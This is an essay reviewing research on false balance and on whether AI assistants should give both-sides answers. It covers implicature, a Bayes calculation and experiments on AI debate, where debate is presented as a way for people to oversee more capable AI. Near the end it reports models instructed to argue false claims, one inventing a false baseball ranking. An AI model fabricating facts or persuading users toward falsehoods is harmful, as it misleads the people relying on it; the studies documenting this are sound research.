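Koehler offers four possible explanations. One is that people don't adjust enough for how the evidence was selected. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even though they knew he was unusual. Readers may likewise give a dissenting economist too much weight even when they know few colleagues agree.

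Alternatively, two opposing comments may lead readers to picture two camps, which pulls their estimates towards an even split. The disagreement might also make readers feel unsure in general and attribute some of that uncertainty to the experts. Or the comments may cancel each other out, adding useless information that dilutes the useful information in the table.

Koehler thinks dilution is the least likely of the four explanations. He also showed some participants two typical, similar reviews of each film, which added little to the information in the table. These reviews did not blur the distinction between good and mediocre films as clashing reviews did. But the evidence against dilution is thin, because in both versions that included typical reviews, the results fell between those for the clashing reviews and those for the table alone, and did not differ significantly from either.

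How an assistant should fix this depends on which explanation is correct. If readers forget how the comments were selected, the assistant should say that an argument comes from a small minority when it presents the argument. If they imagine two equal camps, it could give the views space in proportion to their support. If the clash itself unsettles them, it might help to explain that the disagreement looks sharp because the assistant deliberately chose people who disagree. Koehler proposed experiments along these lines but did not run them.

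### Whether a statement about the experts repairs the damage

Koehler's participants had better information about the weight of evidence than any assistant is likely to supply, and the comments still distorted their impressions. Two other sets of experiments are more encouraging. In *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found in three experiments that arguments against the consensus on climate change lowered people's estimates of expert agreement. This happened even when the consensus view appeared alongside them, and whether or not the dissenter had expertise. When participants then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, the reductions disappeared, and some estimates and beliefs ended up closer to the science than they would otherwise have been.

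Discussing the results in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder*, the psychologist Rapp suggests that people faced with two seemingly equal sides sometimes choose the more comforting one, reasoning that they need not worry if someone says there is nothing to worry about. If so, a both-sides answer may push users towards whichever conclusion requires less of them, even if the assistant doesn't intend to favour it.

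In the first experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017), 714 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The average estimate was 68.9% in a control group and 63.5% among people who had first read a falsely balanced article. The difference was larger among strong supporters of free markets.

Three other groups read extra material before the same article. The first read a forewarning that explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to make scientists seem divided. Their average estimate of expert agreement was 70.0%, about the same as in the control group. The second read a description of several studies that had found 97% agreement, and their average was much higher, at 86.1%. The third read both and averaged 83.9%, so adding the forewarning did not raise the estimate further.

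The forewarning kept the article from misleading people, but it did not correct their existing underestimate of scientific agreement. That makes sense, because people can know that a debate might be staged without knowing how many scientists are on each side. An assistant's general caution that "presenting both views does not mean they are equally supported" would probably have the same limitation. It also leaves the user to work out which view is better supported.

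These results conflict less with Koehler's than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Suppose that readers of a two-sided article estimate expert agreement at 60%, readers of the same article with a statement about the consensus say 85%, and people who see only the statement say 90%. Imundo and Rapp, like Cook and colleagues, measured the kind of gain that takes readers from 60% to 85%, whereas Koehler measured the kind of loss that takes them from 90% to 85%. Koehler could not tell how much the percentages helped, because he had no group that read the comments without them. Cook and colleagues had no group that read about the 97% without the balanced article, so they could not tell how much the article still lowered estimates of agreement.

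Together, the experiments suggest that an assistant that must present both cases should also say where experts stand, and that presenting both will probably still weaken the effect of that statement. Leaving out the minority case might give users the most accurate idea of expert agreement, but they would lose arguments that can help them judge the question.

### Why "most experts agree" may not be enough

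In one experiment, giving people a precise figure for scientific agreement raised their estimates of it more than the vaguer phrase an assistant might naturally add. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) tested different messages in an advertisement on a mock news page shown to 1,116 American adults. People who saw a mobile phone advertisement instead estimated, on average, that 63% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The average estimate was 62% among those who read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists had reached this conclusion, and 78% among those who read that "97.5% of climate scientists" had.

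The vague message did not make people more confident in their estimates either. Those who read it rated their certainty at 46 out of 100, compared with 49 in the control group and 68 among those who read "97.5%". The message may have failed because people take "majority" to mean something like 60%, which is what they already believed. Numerical messages raised estimates about equally among liberals and conservatives. The researchers acknowledge that the more precise messages also tended to state larger numbers, so precision itself may not have made the difference.

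None of these participants read any opposing arguments, and people probably read an advertisement less closely than the answer to a question they asked. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on "most experts agree" alone to correct a both-sides answer. Verbal statements about expert agreement have partly worked in experiments that did include conflicting claims. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports that describing how expert support is split between competing claims reduced the uncertainty that conflicting coverage creates. Koehler cites another experiment in which calling one expert "one of the few who disagrees" did not entirely cancel the effect of false balance.

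Where a statement of expert agreement appears may matter less than how precise it is. Imundo and Rapp put their statement after the opposing arguments, and Cook and colleagues put theirs before. Koehler tried his table in both positions and found no difference in perceived agreement. His participants were more likely to say that the panel agreed enough to guide policy when the economist who supported the proposition spoke first. Always putting the better-supported case first may therefore help an assistant slightly, although this was the only one of Koehler's measures that order affected.

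The content of the opposing case may matter more. In an earlier experiment that Cook and colleagues discuss, information about the 97% consensus lost its benefit when people also read a text that explicitly denied the consensus. The text described a petition against the theory of human-caused warming signed by more than 31,000 people with science degrees, over 99% of whom have no expertise in climate science. The balanced article in Cook's own experiment only implied that scientists were divided, which may be why the consensus information still helped. If the case for one side includes the claim that experts disagree, an assistant should check and answer that claim directly, because a line about the majority elsewhere in the reply may not be enough.

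Few questions have attracted as many surveys of experts as climate change, and an assistant must not invent a percentage to make its answer more persuasive. Where a survey exists, the assistant can report the figure and say who took part. For the minimum wage statement, it would give the split in Koehler's panel instead of saying only that economists disagree. Where no survey exists, it could describe the main reviews of the evidence and their findings.

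### Whether perceived consensus changes people's own beliefs

A user can be wrong about how many scientists accept a claim and still be right about the claim. But the first error may lead to others. According to the *gateway belief model*, which is disputed, learning that experts agree makes people more likely to believe that climate change is happening and caused by humans, and more worried about it. These changes then increase their support for action.

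The psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues tested the model in 2015 on 1,104 people. Most read one of ten versions of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group of 115 read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading. The team concluded that the message had increased belief in climate change and, through that belief, support for action.

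Kahan (2017) reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* and disagreed. The message had raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than the unrelated news did. But on scales of about 100 points, belief that climate change is happening rose only 2.5 points more than in the control group, and support for action rose only 2.1 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The increases in worry and belief in human causes were statistically significant but very small.

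Kahan also objected to the statistical model, which estimated the effect of the message on perceived agreement but relied for the remaining links on correlations across all participants, including those who had read about Star Wars. People whose estimate of agreement rose may also have become more worried, but that would not show that one change caused the other.

In their reply, *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) argued that a message can affect support indirectly even when its overall effect is too small to detect. They said they had tested direct links from the message to the other beliefs and dropped them because the links disappeared once they controlled for perceived agreement. They also attributed the lack of significance to the small control group. They pointed to a replication with 6,301 people, split almost equally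 between message and control, in which the message significantly increased every belief in the model and support for action. Kahan responded to the replication by arguing that a large enough sample will make even a trivial difference significant.

The replication makes it hard to argue that the message has no effect, but the original data suggest that the effect is small. Dividing 2.5 by 12.8 gives about a fifth of a point of extra belief for every point of perceived agreement. At that rate, the 5.4-point drop that Cook and colleagues found after a balanced article would lower belief in climate change by about one point out of 100. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines different samples and assumes that the message works entirely through perceived agreement. But it is consistent with Cook and colleagues' finding that false balance had no significant effect on people's own acceptance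 of human-caused warming, trust in climate scientists or support for climate policy.

The link looks stronger for vaccines. In Dixon and Clarke's experiment, the balanced article reduced people's own certainty as well as their belief that experts agreed. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) instead told some participants about the medical consensus. Those participants estimated agreement at 89.8% on average, compared with 83.9% in the control group. Their belief in a link with autism was lower by roughly half a standard deviation, and their support for vaccination was higher. The size of these effects is uncertain because the control group had only 43 people.

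Politics may account for some of the difference. Views on climate change in the United States are closely tied to political outlook. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, support for free markets predicted acceptance of human-caused warming far better than anything the participants read. People with no political stake in an answer may have more reason to follow the experts. If so, a false impression that experts disagree could affect a patient's decision about knee surgery more than a committed voter's view of climate change.

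Some researchers have worried that telling people about a consensus could backfire and make sceptics more sceptical. An earlier study by Cook and Lewandowsky found this among Americans with strong free-market views, and Kahan cites a similar result among politically sophisticated Republicans. In Cook and colleagues' larger sample, information about the consensus raised estimates of expert agreement at all levels of free-market support, but it tended to lower trust in climate scientists among the strongest supporters of free markets. An assistant that reports a consensus may therefore correct such users' beliefs about what experts think without persuading them that the experts are right.

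The effects may also fade. Kahan describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message made people more likely to believe that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, their beliefs no longer differed significantly from their beliefs before the message. Their support for climate policies had not risen at either point. Participants saw the message only once, but someone who consults an assistant every week could see the same false balance or correction many times.

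## What a both-sides answer implies about the evidence

Koehler's participants misjudged how far experts agreed even when shown the exact percentages, which looks like poor reasoning. But most people who ask an assistant a question don't have such figures, so it may be reasonable for them to conclude from a both-sides answer that the question is open, even though that conclusion may be wrong.

### How true sentences can mislead

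Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and the assistant replies: "Some people believe vaccines can trigger autism and point to children whose symptoms appeared soon after a jab. Others reject the link and point to studies that found none." Both sentences are true, but the parent will probably conclude the matter is unresolved, although the assistant never said so.

The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the word *implicature* for what a speaker means or implies without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She has not said she will miss the party, but Alan will take her to mean that. If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has misled him without lying.

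Grice explained such cases by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. They try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. In one of his examples, A is planning a holiday in France, hopes to visit a friend, and asks B where the friend lives. B says, "Somewhere in the South of France." A obviously needs a more precise answer, so A concludes that B does not know the town. The parent asked whether the claim is true, and can similarly reason that an assistant that knew which side the evidence supported would presumably have said so. The parent can then conclude that the evidence presumably does not settle the question.

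B could have avoided this by openly opting out. "I'd rather not say" leaves A without the address but does not suggest that B doesn't know it. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude opt out in a similar way. If an assistant gives a both-sides answer without saying that it is opting out, that answer looks like the best one it has.

In *Epistemic Norms and ‘He Said/She Said’ Reporting*, Simion (2016) applies Grice's rules to news stories that quote two opponents and add nothing else. People expect the news to tell them what is known about matters that concern them. They may therefore assume that the quotations bear on whether the claim is true, and that the reporter has nothing more to offer in the time available.

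Her main case is Sarah Palin's claim, in August 2009, that Barack Obama's health reform would make sick and disabled people appear before a "death panel". Reporters could have found that this was false by checking the proposals, but more than 60% of mainstream American outlets simply quoted Palin and then someone from Obama's side. A month later, 30% of people in a poll believed that the reform would create death panels. The share was higher among those who said they were following the debate very closely, so close attention to the coverage evidently did not protect people from believing the claim. The poll cannot show that the both-sides format was responsible, because committed opponents of the reform may have been especially likely both to follow the debate and to believe Palin.

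Simion excuses the both-sides format only when the public needs the news before a reporter could check it. A warning that a bridge is about to collapse might be that urgent, but few questions to an assistant are.

### From a dispute to suspended judgement

Terzian's *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* examines what audiences infer from a reported dispute. Its explanation relies on *higher-order evidence*, which Dorst's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2020) describes as "evidence about evidence". Levy's *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019) gives an example. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out half of a restaurant bill, and one gets £34 while the other gets £36. Both should now be less sure of their sums, even though the prices on the menu have not changed. If one of them had a doctorate in mathematics and the calculation were hard, the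 other should suspect their own answer first.

Terzian is interested in people who watch others disagree. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied that it was. Read refused, but the broadcast went ahead with someone else in his place. By staging a debate on that question, the BBC presented the reality of climate change as disputed. A listener who trusts the BBC will accept that the dispute is genuine. The listener will then presume that the evidence does not settle the matter, since two credible people still disagree, and will suspend judgement.

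Most listeners cannot assess climate science for themselves, and the BBC may be their main source on what scientists think. Terzian therefore argues that their mistake can be a rational response to misleading evidence, and that the broadcaster bears most of the responsibility. The BBC probably did not intend to deceive anyone, but it could foresee what listeners would conclude, which in her view makes it reckless or negligent. A developer that chose a both-sides default for settled questions could be criticized for the same reason.

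She takes her account of the listener's reasoning from the philosophers Aikin and Casey, who call it *bothsiderism*. People take persistent disagreement as a sign that the evidence is inconclusive, and infer that they should be modest. This may mean suspending judgement, keeping every voice in the conversation, avoiding partisanship or splitting the difference. Splitting the difference is the easiest of these to ridicule, since someone who hears one person argue for twelve gods and another for none should not conclude that there are six.

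Modesty can also be the right response. Terzian imagines taking an unsigned painting to two art historians who disagree about whether it is by a famous artist. Nothing suggests that either is more reliable, so it makes sense to suspend judgement. If a newspaper reports a similar disagreement but doesn't mention that one historian used a method most of the profession considers unreliable, the reader seems to have just as good a reason to suspend judgement, even though the evidence is lopsided.

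Continuing disagreement is a good sign that a question is open when the evidence is incomplete or hard to interpret, but a poor sign when one party is incompetent or has an interest in prolonging the argument. Readers could often tell which is the case if they knew who holds each view, how many others share it and how they reached it, but both-sides answers tend to leave these details out.

Political controversy is a particularly unreliable sign that the evidence is divided. At her Senate confirmation hearing in 2020, the judge Amy Coney Barrett accepted that COVID-19 is infectious and that smoking causes cancer, but would not say whether climate change was happening, which she called "a very contentious matter of public debate". She also cited a judge's duty not to express views on public policy. That would be a reasonable ground for not commenting on a carbon tax, but political disagreement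 is little evidence about whether the planet is warming. An assistant that gave both sides whenever a subject was politically heated would treat the question of whether the planet is warming the same way as the question of whether to tax carbon.

### What a platform adds

According to Levy, merely giving someone a platform provides evidence for their view. A university or newspaper that invites someone has chosen them over many others, which suggests that they are competent and sincere. How much credibility they gain depends on the venue's prestige and how people think it selects speakers. A speaker on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner gains none, because nobody selected them. *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary promoting the discredited idea that root-canal treatment causes cancer, gained a little credibility from appearing on Netflix and Amazon, which are not very selective, but would have gained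 none from appearing on YouTube, where anyone can upload a film.

Levy adds that later argument cannot remove the credibility an invitation gives a speaker. An audience member may refute a climate sceptic's case, but the university still thought the sceptic worth inviting. Learning more about the invitation can weaken the effect, for instance if the speaker is the dean's cousin or made a large donation. He concludes that the risk of creating misleading evidence sometimes justifies refusing a platform. His academic article, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), more cautiously treats this risk as a powerful consideration that other considerations may outweigh.

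Peters and Nottelmann (2021) point out in *Weighing the costs* that refusing a platform also creates higher-order evidence. If a university keeps dissenters away, outsiders may wonder whether its consensus has survived criticism or avoided it. The people who decide whom to exclude also cannot fully trust their own judgement, because political bias is likely to be strongest on the subjects where exclusion is most controversial. Peters and Nottelmann claim only that Levy has not weighed these drawbacks against the benefits, not that the drawbacks are always greater. In reply to a reader's comment, Levy accepted that exclusion can lend a view legitimacy and said that the balance of risks might differ from issue to issue.

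An assistant faces a milder version of this dilemma. If it never mentioned the claim that vaccines cause autism, a parent who had already read it elsewhere might suspect a cover-up. Presenting the claim as one of two sides would lend it some credibility. But an assistant can explain why it mentions the claim: "You may have seen this online, and researchers who tested it found no link." If Levy is right, the first half of that sentence also matters, because the parent learns from it that the assistant included the claim for its popularity, not its merit.

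### How much a reader should infer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a both-sides answer should change a reader's mind. The result depends on how often the source gives both sides on open questions and how often it does so on settled ones. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks that a question is equally likely to be open or settled. They believe that the source gives both sides on 90% of open questions and 30% of settled ones. After a both-sides answer, the probability that the question is open is:

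(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

Out of 1,000 questions, 500 are open and 500 are settled. The source gives both sides on 450 of the open questions and 150 of the settled ones, so 450 of its 600 both-sides answers, or 75%, concern open questions. Only 50 of the 400 questions it answers plainly are open, so a plain answer should lower the reader's estimate that a question is open from 50% to 12.5%.

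If a source gives both sides on every question, the format carries no information about whether a question is open. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are open and all of them get the same treatment. The reader's estimate that any one of them is open should stay at 50%. The arguments in the answer may still help a reader who can judge them.

| What the reader believes about the source | Gives both sides on open questions | Gives both sides on settled questions | Chance that the question is open after a both-sides answer |
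|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Very selective | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Always gives both sides | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Equally likely to be selective (90% and 30%) or to give both sides always | 95% | 65% | 59% |

Suppose an assistant gives both sides on every question, but its users believe it is selective. They will put the chance that each question is open at 75%, although only half of the questions are open. Users who believe the assistant is very selective will put the chance at 95%, which is a larger error. A reputation for good judgement therefore makes an indiscriminate both-sides default more misleading.

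Users who know about the default avoid this error, but they miss information that a selective assistant would give them. With a selective assistant, a reader could guess "open" after every both-sides answer and "settled" after every plain one, and be right about 800 of the 1,000 questions. With an assistant that always gives both sides, the reader could do no better than chance and would be right about 500.

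People seldom start at 50%. A parent who thought there was a 5% chance that the vaccine question was open would move to about 14% after a both-sides answer from the selective source. That shift is smaller than the one from 50%, but it nearly triples the parent's estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for plain answers on settled facts, so a user who has read their policies has some reason to expect both sides only when the facts are unsettled. That expectation may be wrong for politics. Gemini gave both sides on nearly every question in the Washington Post's test, and anyone who knew that would learn very little from seeing both sides in one of its political answers. The harm depends on what users believe about their assistants, which the philosophical argument cannot establish.

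### Replies to the argument

A defender of the both-sides default could point out that speakers can cancel an implicature. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all of them do, but can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. An assistant could similarly add, "I present both sides of every disputed question, whatever the evidence." A parent who believed this would no longer take the format as a sign that the question was open. But in the example, the notice only brings them back from 75% to 50%. To tell them more, the assistant would have to say that the evidence strongly favours one side, which would be a weight-of-evidence answer. In experiments, weight-of-evidence statements repair much of the damage, though perhaps not all of it.

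The notice would also have to appear where users see it. Context can cancel an implicature without an explicit statement, but only if the relevant fact is obvious to the listener, and a sentence in a developer's rulebook is not obvious to users who haven't read it. Terzian doubts that broadcasters can cancel the implication at all. A presenter who exposed a guest as incompetent would undermine the station's decision to invite him, and might damage listeners' trust in the station. This is less of a problem for an assistant, which doesn't invite guests and can qualify a claim in the same sentence that reports it.

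Users can also ask a follow-up question. This works well for people who know that the assistant always gives both sides, because they realise that its answer told them nothing about the state of the evidence. But people who are misled into thinking that the evidence is inconclusive have little reason to ask, because they think they already know what the assistant would say.

Another reply is that an assistant only answers questions, whereas a broadcaster decides which views to promote. Levy's account partly supports this. If a user asks what people who link vaccines to autism argue, the user has chosen the view, and the assistant lends it little credibility by explaining it. But if a user asks only "Do vaccines cause autism?", an assistant that presents both sides has chosen to treat the claim as a debate. A parent who reads that answer can still infer that the assistant would have said "no"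 if the evidence allowed, whether or not anybody was given a platform. Sometimes the assistant also chooses the view. If someone asks about the drawbacks of root-canal treatment and the assistant lists cancer as one that some people fear, it has selected that claim much as Netflix selected the film.

Grice's theory has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasoning that predicts real implicatures also predicts many that nobody draws, and it often fails to determine which of several a speaker intends. A user might infer from a both-sides answer that the evidence is evenly balanced, that the assistant does not know, or that its developer has told it to stay out of arguments. Users who draw the last conclusion may not be misled about the evidence, and they could become more common as people get used to chatbots. The calculation with Bayes' rule does not depend on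 Grice's theory. It applies to anyone who thinks a source is even somewhat more likely to give both sides when a question is open. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance that a company policy requires both sides should raise their probability that the question is open from 50% to 59%.

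## When opposing arguments help people judge

Even when a both-sides answer misleads people about the state of the evidence, they may learn from the arguments in it. Defenders of balance have long claimed that people who encounter arguments against their own view understand their opponents better and judge more carefully. Both claims have some support, but most of it comes from comparing two-sided presentations with one-sided ones, and an assistant that states a position can also present the other side.

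### Understanding people who disagree

Political theorists widely assumed that citizens benefit from hearing views they oppose, but researchers had not yet demonstrated it when Mutz (2002) wrote *Cross-cutting Social Networks*. Mutz analysed national survey data about the people respondents discussed politics with. Respondents who had more contact with political views opposed to their own (*cross-cutting exposure*) knew more reasons why someone might hold those views. Mutz also studied political tolerance, roughly a willingness to let people one dislikes speak, organise and take part in public life.

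A survey can't show whether having friends who vote for the other side helps people understand it, or whether people who already understand it find it easier to keep such friends. Mutz therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which she controlled whether participants encountered views that opposed or matched their own. The results supported the claim that exposure to opposing views makes people more tolerant. The evidence that it also teaches people their opponents' reasons comes mainly from the survey, though people who hear those reasons very likely learn some of them.

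These benefits matter most in value disputes. An opponent of the death penalty who can explain why others support it has learned something that statistics on deterrence can't show. But Mutz's respondents were describing conversations with people they knew. ChatGPT can give a user the other side's reasons but not that personal relationship, which may account for much of the tolerance.

People learn unfamiliar arguments from chatbots, but apparently no more than from a search engine. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people who explored a debated topic with a chatbot reported an average of 2.77 new arguments, compared with 2.58 for those who used a search engine, a difference well within the margin of error. Participants with strong attitudes may have had the most to learn about the other side, but they reported fewer new arguments than those who were undecided or held weaker views.

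Users may also trust an assistant more if it presents the opposing case alongside their own. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot that reinforced users' views, one that opposed them and one that gave both sides. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. But people who talked to the opposing chatbot tended to praise its reasoning and logic, so trust ratings are a poor measure of how much an argument made somebody think.

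### What people miss when they hear one side

Hearing only one side can distort people's judgement even when they know the other side is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed this in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, using six short legal disputes. In one, a union representative named David Thornton visits a drugstore to talk to the staff on the shop floor, as he has done for three years. A manager tells him he will be arrested unless he leaves or meets the staff in a back room during their breaks. He refuses, the police handcuff him, and he later sues for false arrest.

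All 137 students in the first experiment read the background to each dispute. Some then read the arguments for both parties, while others read one party's arguments or none. All of them estimated how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The experimenters repeatedly reminded students who had not read both sides that the voters had. The arguments added no new facts, so a student who thought about it could have guessed most of what the other party would argue.

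The students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff if they had read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 if they had read only the defendant's, and 11.3 if they had read both. Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. These ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide among students who had read one side and 11.1 among those who had read both, so the students who had read one side were more confident.

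Students who had read only one side were not more accurate. Those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments missed the true share of votes by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 points for those who had read both sides. Students who had read only the defendant's arguments also missed by 18 points, so reading only one side did not always make predictions worse. When the researchers repeated the experiment with videos of actors playing the lawyers, the bias grew to nearly five votes, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The task does not show who deserved to win, and it slightly favours people who read both sides, because they were predicting the votes of others who had read the same material.

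The bias was largest when the two cases were about equally persuasive, and small when the voters were nearly unanimous. This suggests that the other side's arguments matter more when the question is close. A user who hears only one side of a dispute over a large minimum wage rise could be seriously misled, but leaving out a weak case may do little harm.

People who read both sides were less confident but at least as accurate, which complicates the complaint that balance makes people less certain. Koehler describes similar research in which people were less confident when clues conflicted, even though conflicting clues were better guides than clues that agreed. Lower confidence after a both-sides answer is a fault only if the evidence justified more confidence, as it did for readers of balanced articles on vaccines and autism.

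An assistant may not need to write out the opposing case to get some of this benefit. In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side of each of two disputes. Before estimating the votes, half of the students rated whether the missing arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering this question reduced the gap between the estimates of students who read the plaintiff's side and those who read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the missing case to be only slightly weaker, so the gap had apparently come more from failing to think about the other side than from having a low opinion of it.

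Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had proposed a related explanation for overconfidence, that people focus on evidence for the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. They asked participants to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and stating their confidence. Brenner and colleagues thought a similar exercise might further reduce the bias from one-sided evidence. An assistant could ask users for such a list, though many people asking about their knee would find this tiresome.

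### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A both-sides answer can include an objection without saying whether anyone has a good reply. Psychologists have studied this distinction in persuasion since the 1940s, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested one-sided and two-sided messages on American soldiers. In later research, messages that raise objections and answer them have generally persuaded somewhat better than one-sided messages, while messages that only mention objections have generally had no such advantage. People who have heard an objection answered also tend to be less swayed when they meet it again, because they already have a reply.

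Answering objections in advance is useful on a settled question because it helps protect people from being misled later, although a skilled advocate can also answer objections to a false claim. Suppose an assistant tells a parent that some children first showed signs of autism soon after a vaccination, then explains that these signs often become noticeable at about the age when children receive several vaccines. If a relative later mentions such a child, the parent will recognise the argument and know what is wrong with it. A parent who has read only a list of arguments on each side won't have seen that explanation. The warning about the tobacco industry's staged debate, which stopped a balanced article from misleading readers about climate scientists, worked on a similar principle, although it exposed a tactic instead of answering a particular claim.

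Debate takes this further, because the reply comes from an opponent whose job is to find weaknesses. In an invented example, a list might cite one study for the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, and another against it. In a debate, the side defending the claim could point out that the opposing study had tested a cloth mask against no mask, so it doesn't show how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The other side would then have to defend the study or find a better one. Researchers originally proposed debates between AI systems to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

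### Two AI advisers compared with one

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, each either true or false according to published research. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants first judged whether a claim was true and gave their confidence in that judgement. In debate sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time.

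Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debate sessions but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in sessions with a lone adviser. The lone adviser harmed the accuracy of people with mainstream views most. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of their sessions with a lone adviser, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Their Brier score, which penalises confident errors and is better when lower, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with a lone adviser. Someone who gave 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the debate group.

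*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with stronger debaters and less familiar subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on ten scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as believing that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant judged one question, for example whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research.

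Among people who read a debate on the question they were judging, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those with a lone adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. The debate group clearly improved, but it started lower and finished not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gap of about nine points between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 100 people.

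Carro and colleagues also tested whether the debate helped people answer a related question it had not covered. Those participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same score but not significantly better than chance. Confidence after a debate was somewhat informative. Across two groups that had read debates, combined, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in those groups.

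Earlier experiments on AI debate had mixed results, and Carro and colleagues' review suggests this was because the debaters only sometimes had information that the judge lacked. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, debate did better than a lone adviser. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Someone asking an assistant about vaccines is usually in the first situation, because the assistant can draw on research that they have not read.

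Neither Rahman nor Carro compared a debate with a plain list of the same arguments, so their experiments cannot show how much the replies contributed. Rahman and colleagues' transcript analysis gives some reason to doubt that the replies accounted for most of the effect. Debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims, but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% or 8%. A careful list could include much of that conflicting evidence. Debate also rewards performance to some extent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical style can sway people's verdicts whichever side is right.

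### How reliable a single adviser has to be

The lone adviser in these experiments is a poor stand-in for an assistant that states a calibrated position. The researchers told it which answer to defend, and it argued just as hard when that answer was false. An honest assistant would choose the side it thought better supported and say how sure it was. It would still sometimes be wrong, so whether users do better with its verdict than with arguments for both sides depends on how often it is right.

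Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Combining their figures for sessions in which the lone adviser argued for the true answer, participants ended up right about 84% of the time. When it argued for the false answer, they were right about 37% of the time. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be:

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

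When *p* is above about 0.70, this exceeds the 70% accuracy people achieved after debates. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct comparison, because its single adviser chose its own answer. Crowdworkers checked claims that other people had written to be deceptive. One group read a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. Another group read the model's arguments for and against each claim side by side, without rebuttals.

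When the single verdict was right, people who saw it judged correctly 87% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw both cases. When it was wrong, the rates were 35% for people who saw the verdict and 56% for people who saw both cases. Showing both cases therefore helped people catch the model's errors but made them worse at recognising its correct answers. The model was right often enough that people who saw the single verdict were more accurate overall, by roughly five percentage points.

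The participants' comments show how a pair of arguments can help. Many chose whichever case seemed stronger, and some noticed that the model had effectively conceded the point when it was supposed to argue for the false side. But the model could also invent a convincing falsehood. It said the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins when asked to support that false claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when asked to refute it. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had to guess which ranking was real. Current models invent fewer facts but can also argue a false case more fluently, so it is unclear whether the results would be better or worse today.

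Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a mixture of the two formats. Participants saw an AI's answer to a difficult science or mathematics problem and had to decide whether it was correct, which it was half the time. Some also read an argument for the answer, while others read arguments for and against it. People who read only the supporting argument accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 74.0% of the right ones, compared with 46.9% and 67.7% among those who read both arguments. Because the AI still endorses one answer, this format resembles a stated position with counterarguments attached more than a both-sides answer.

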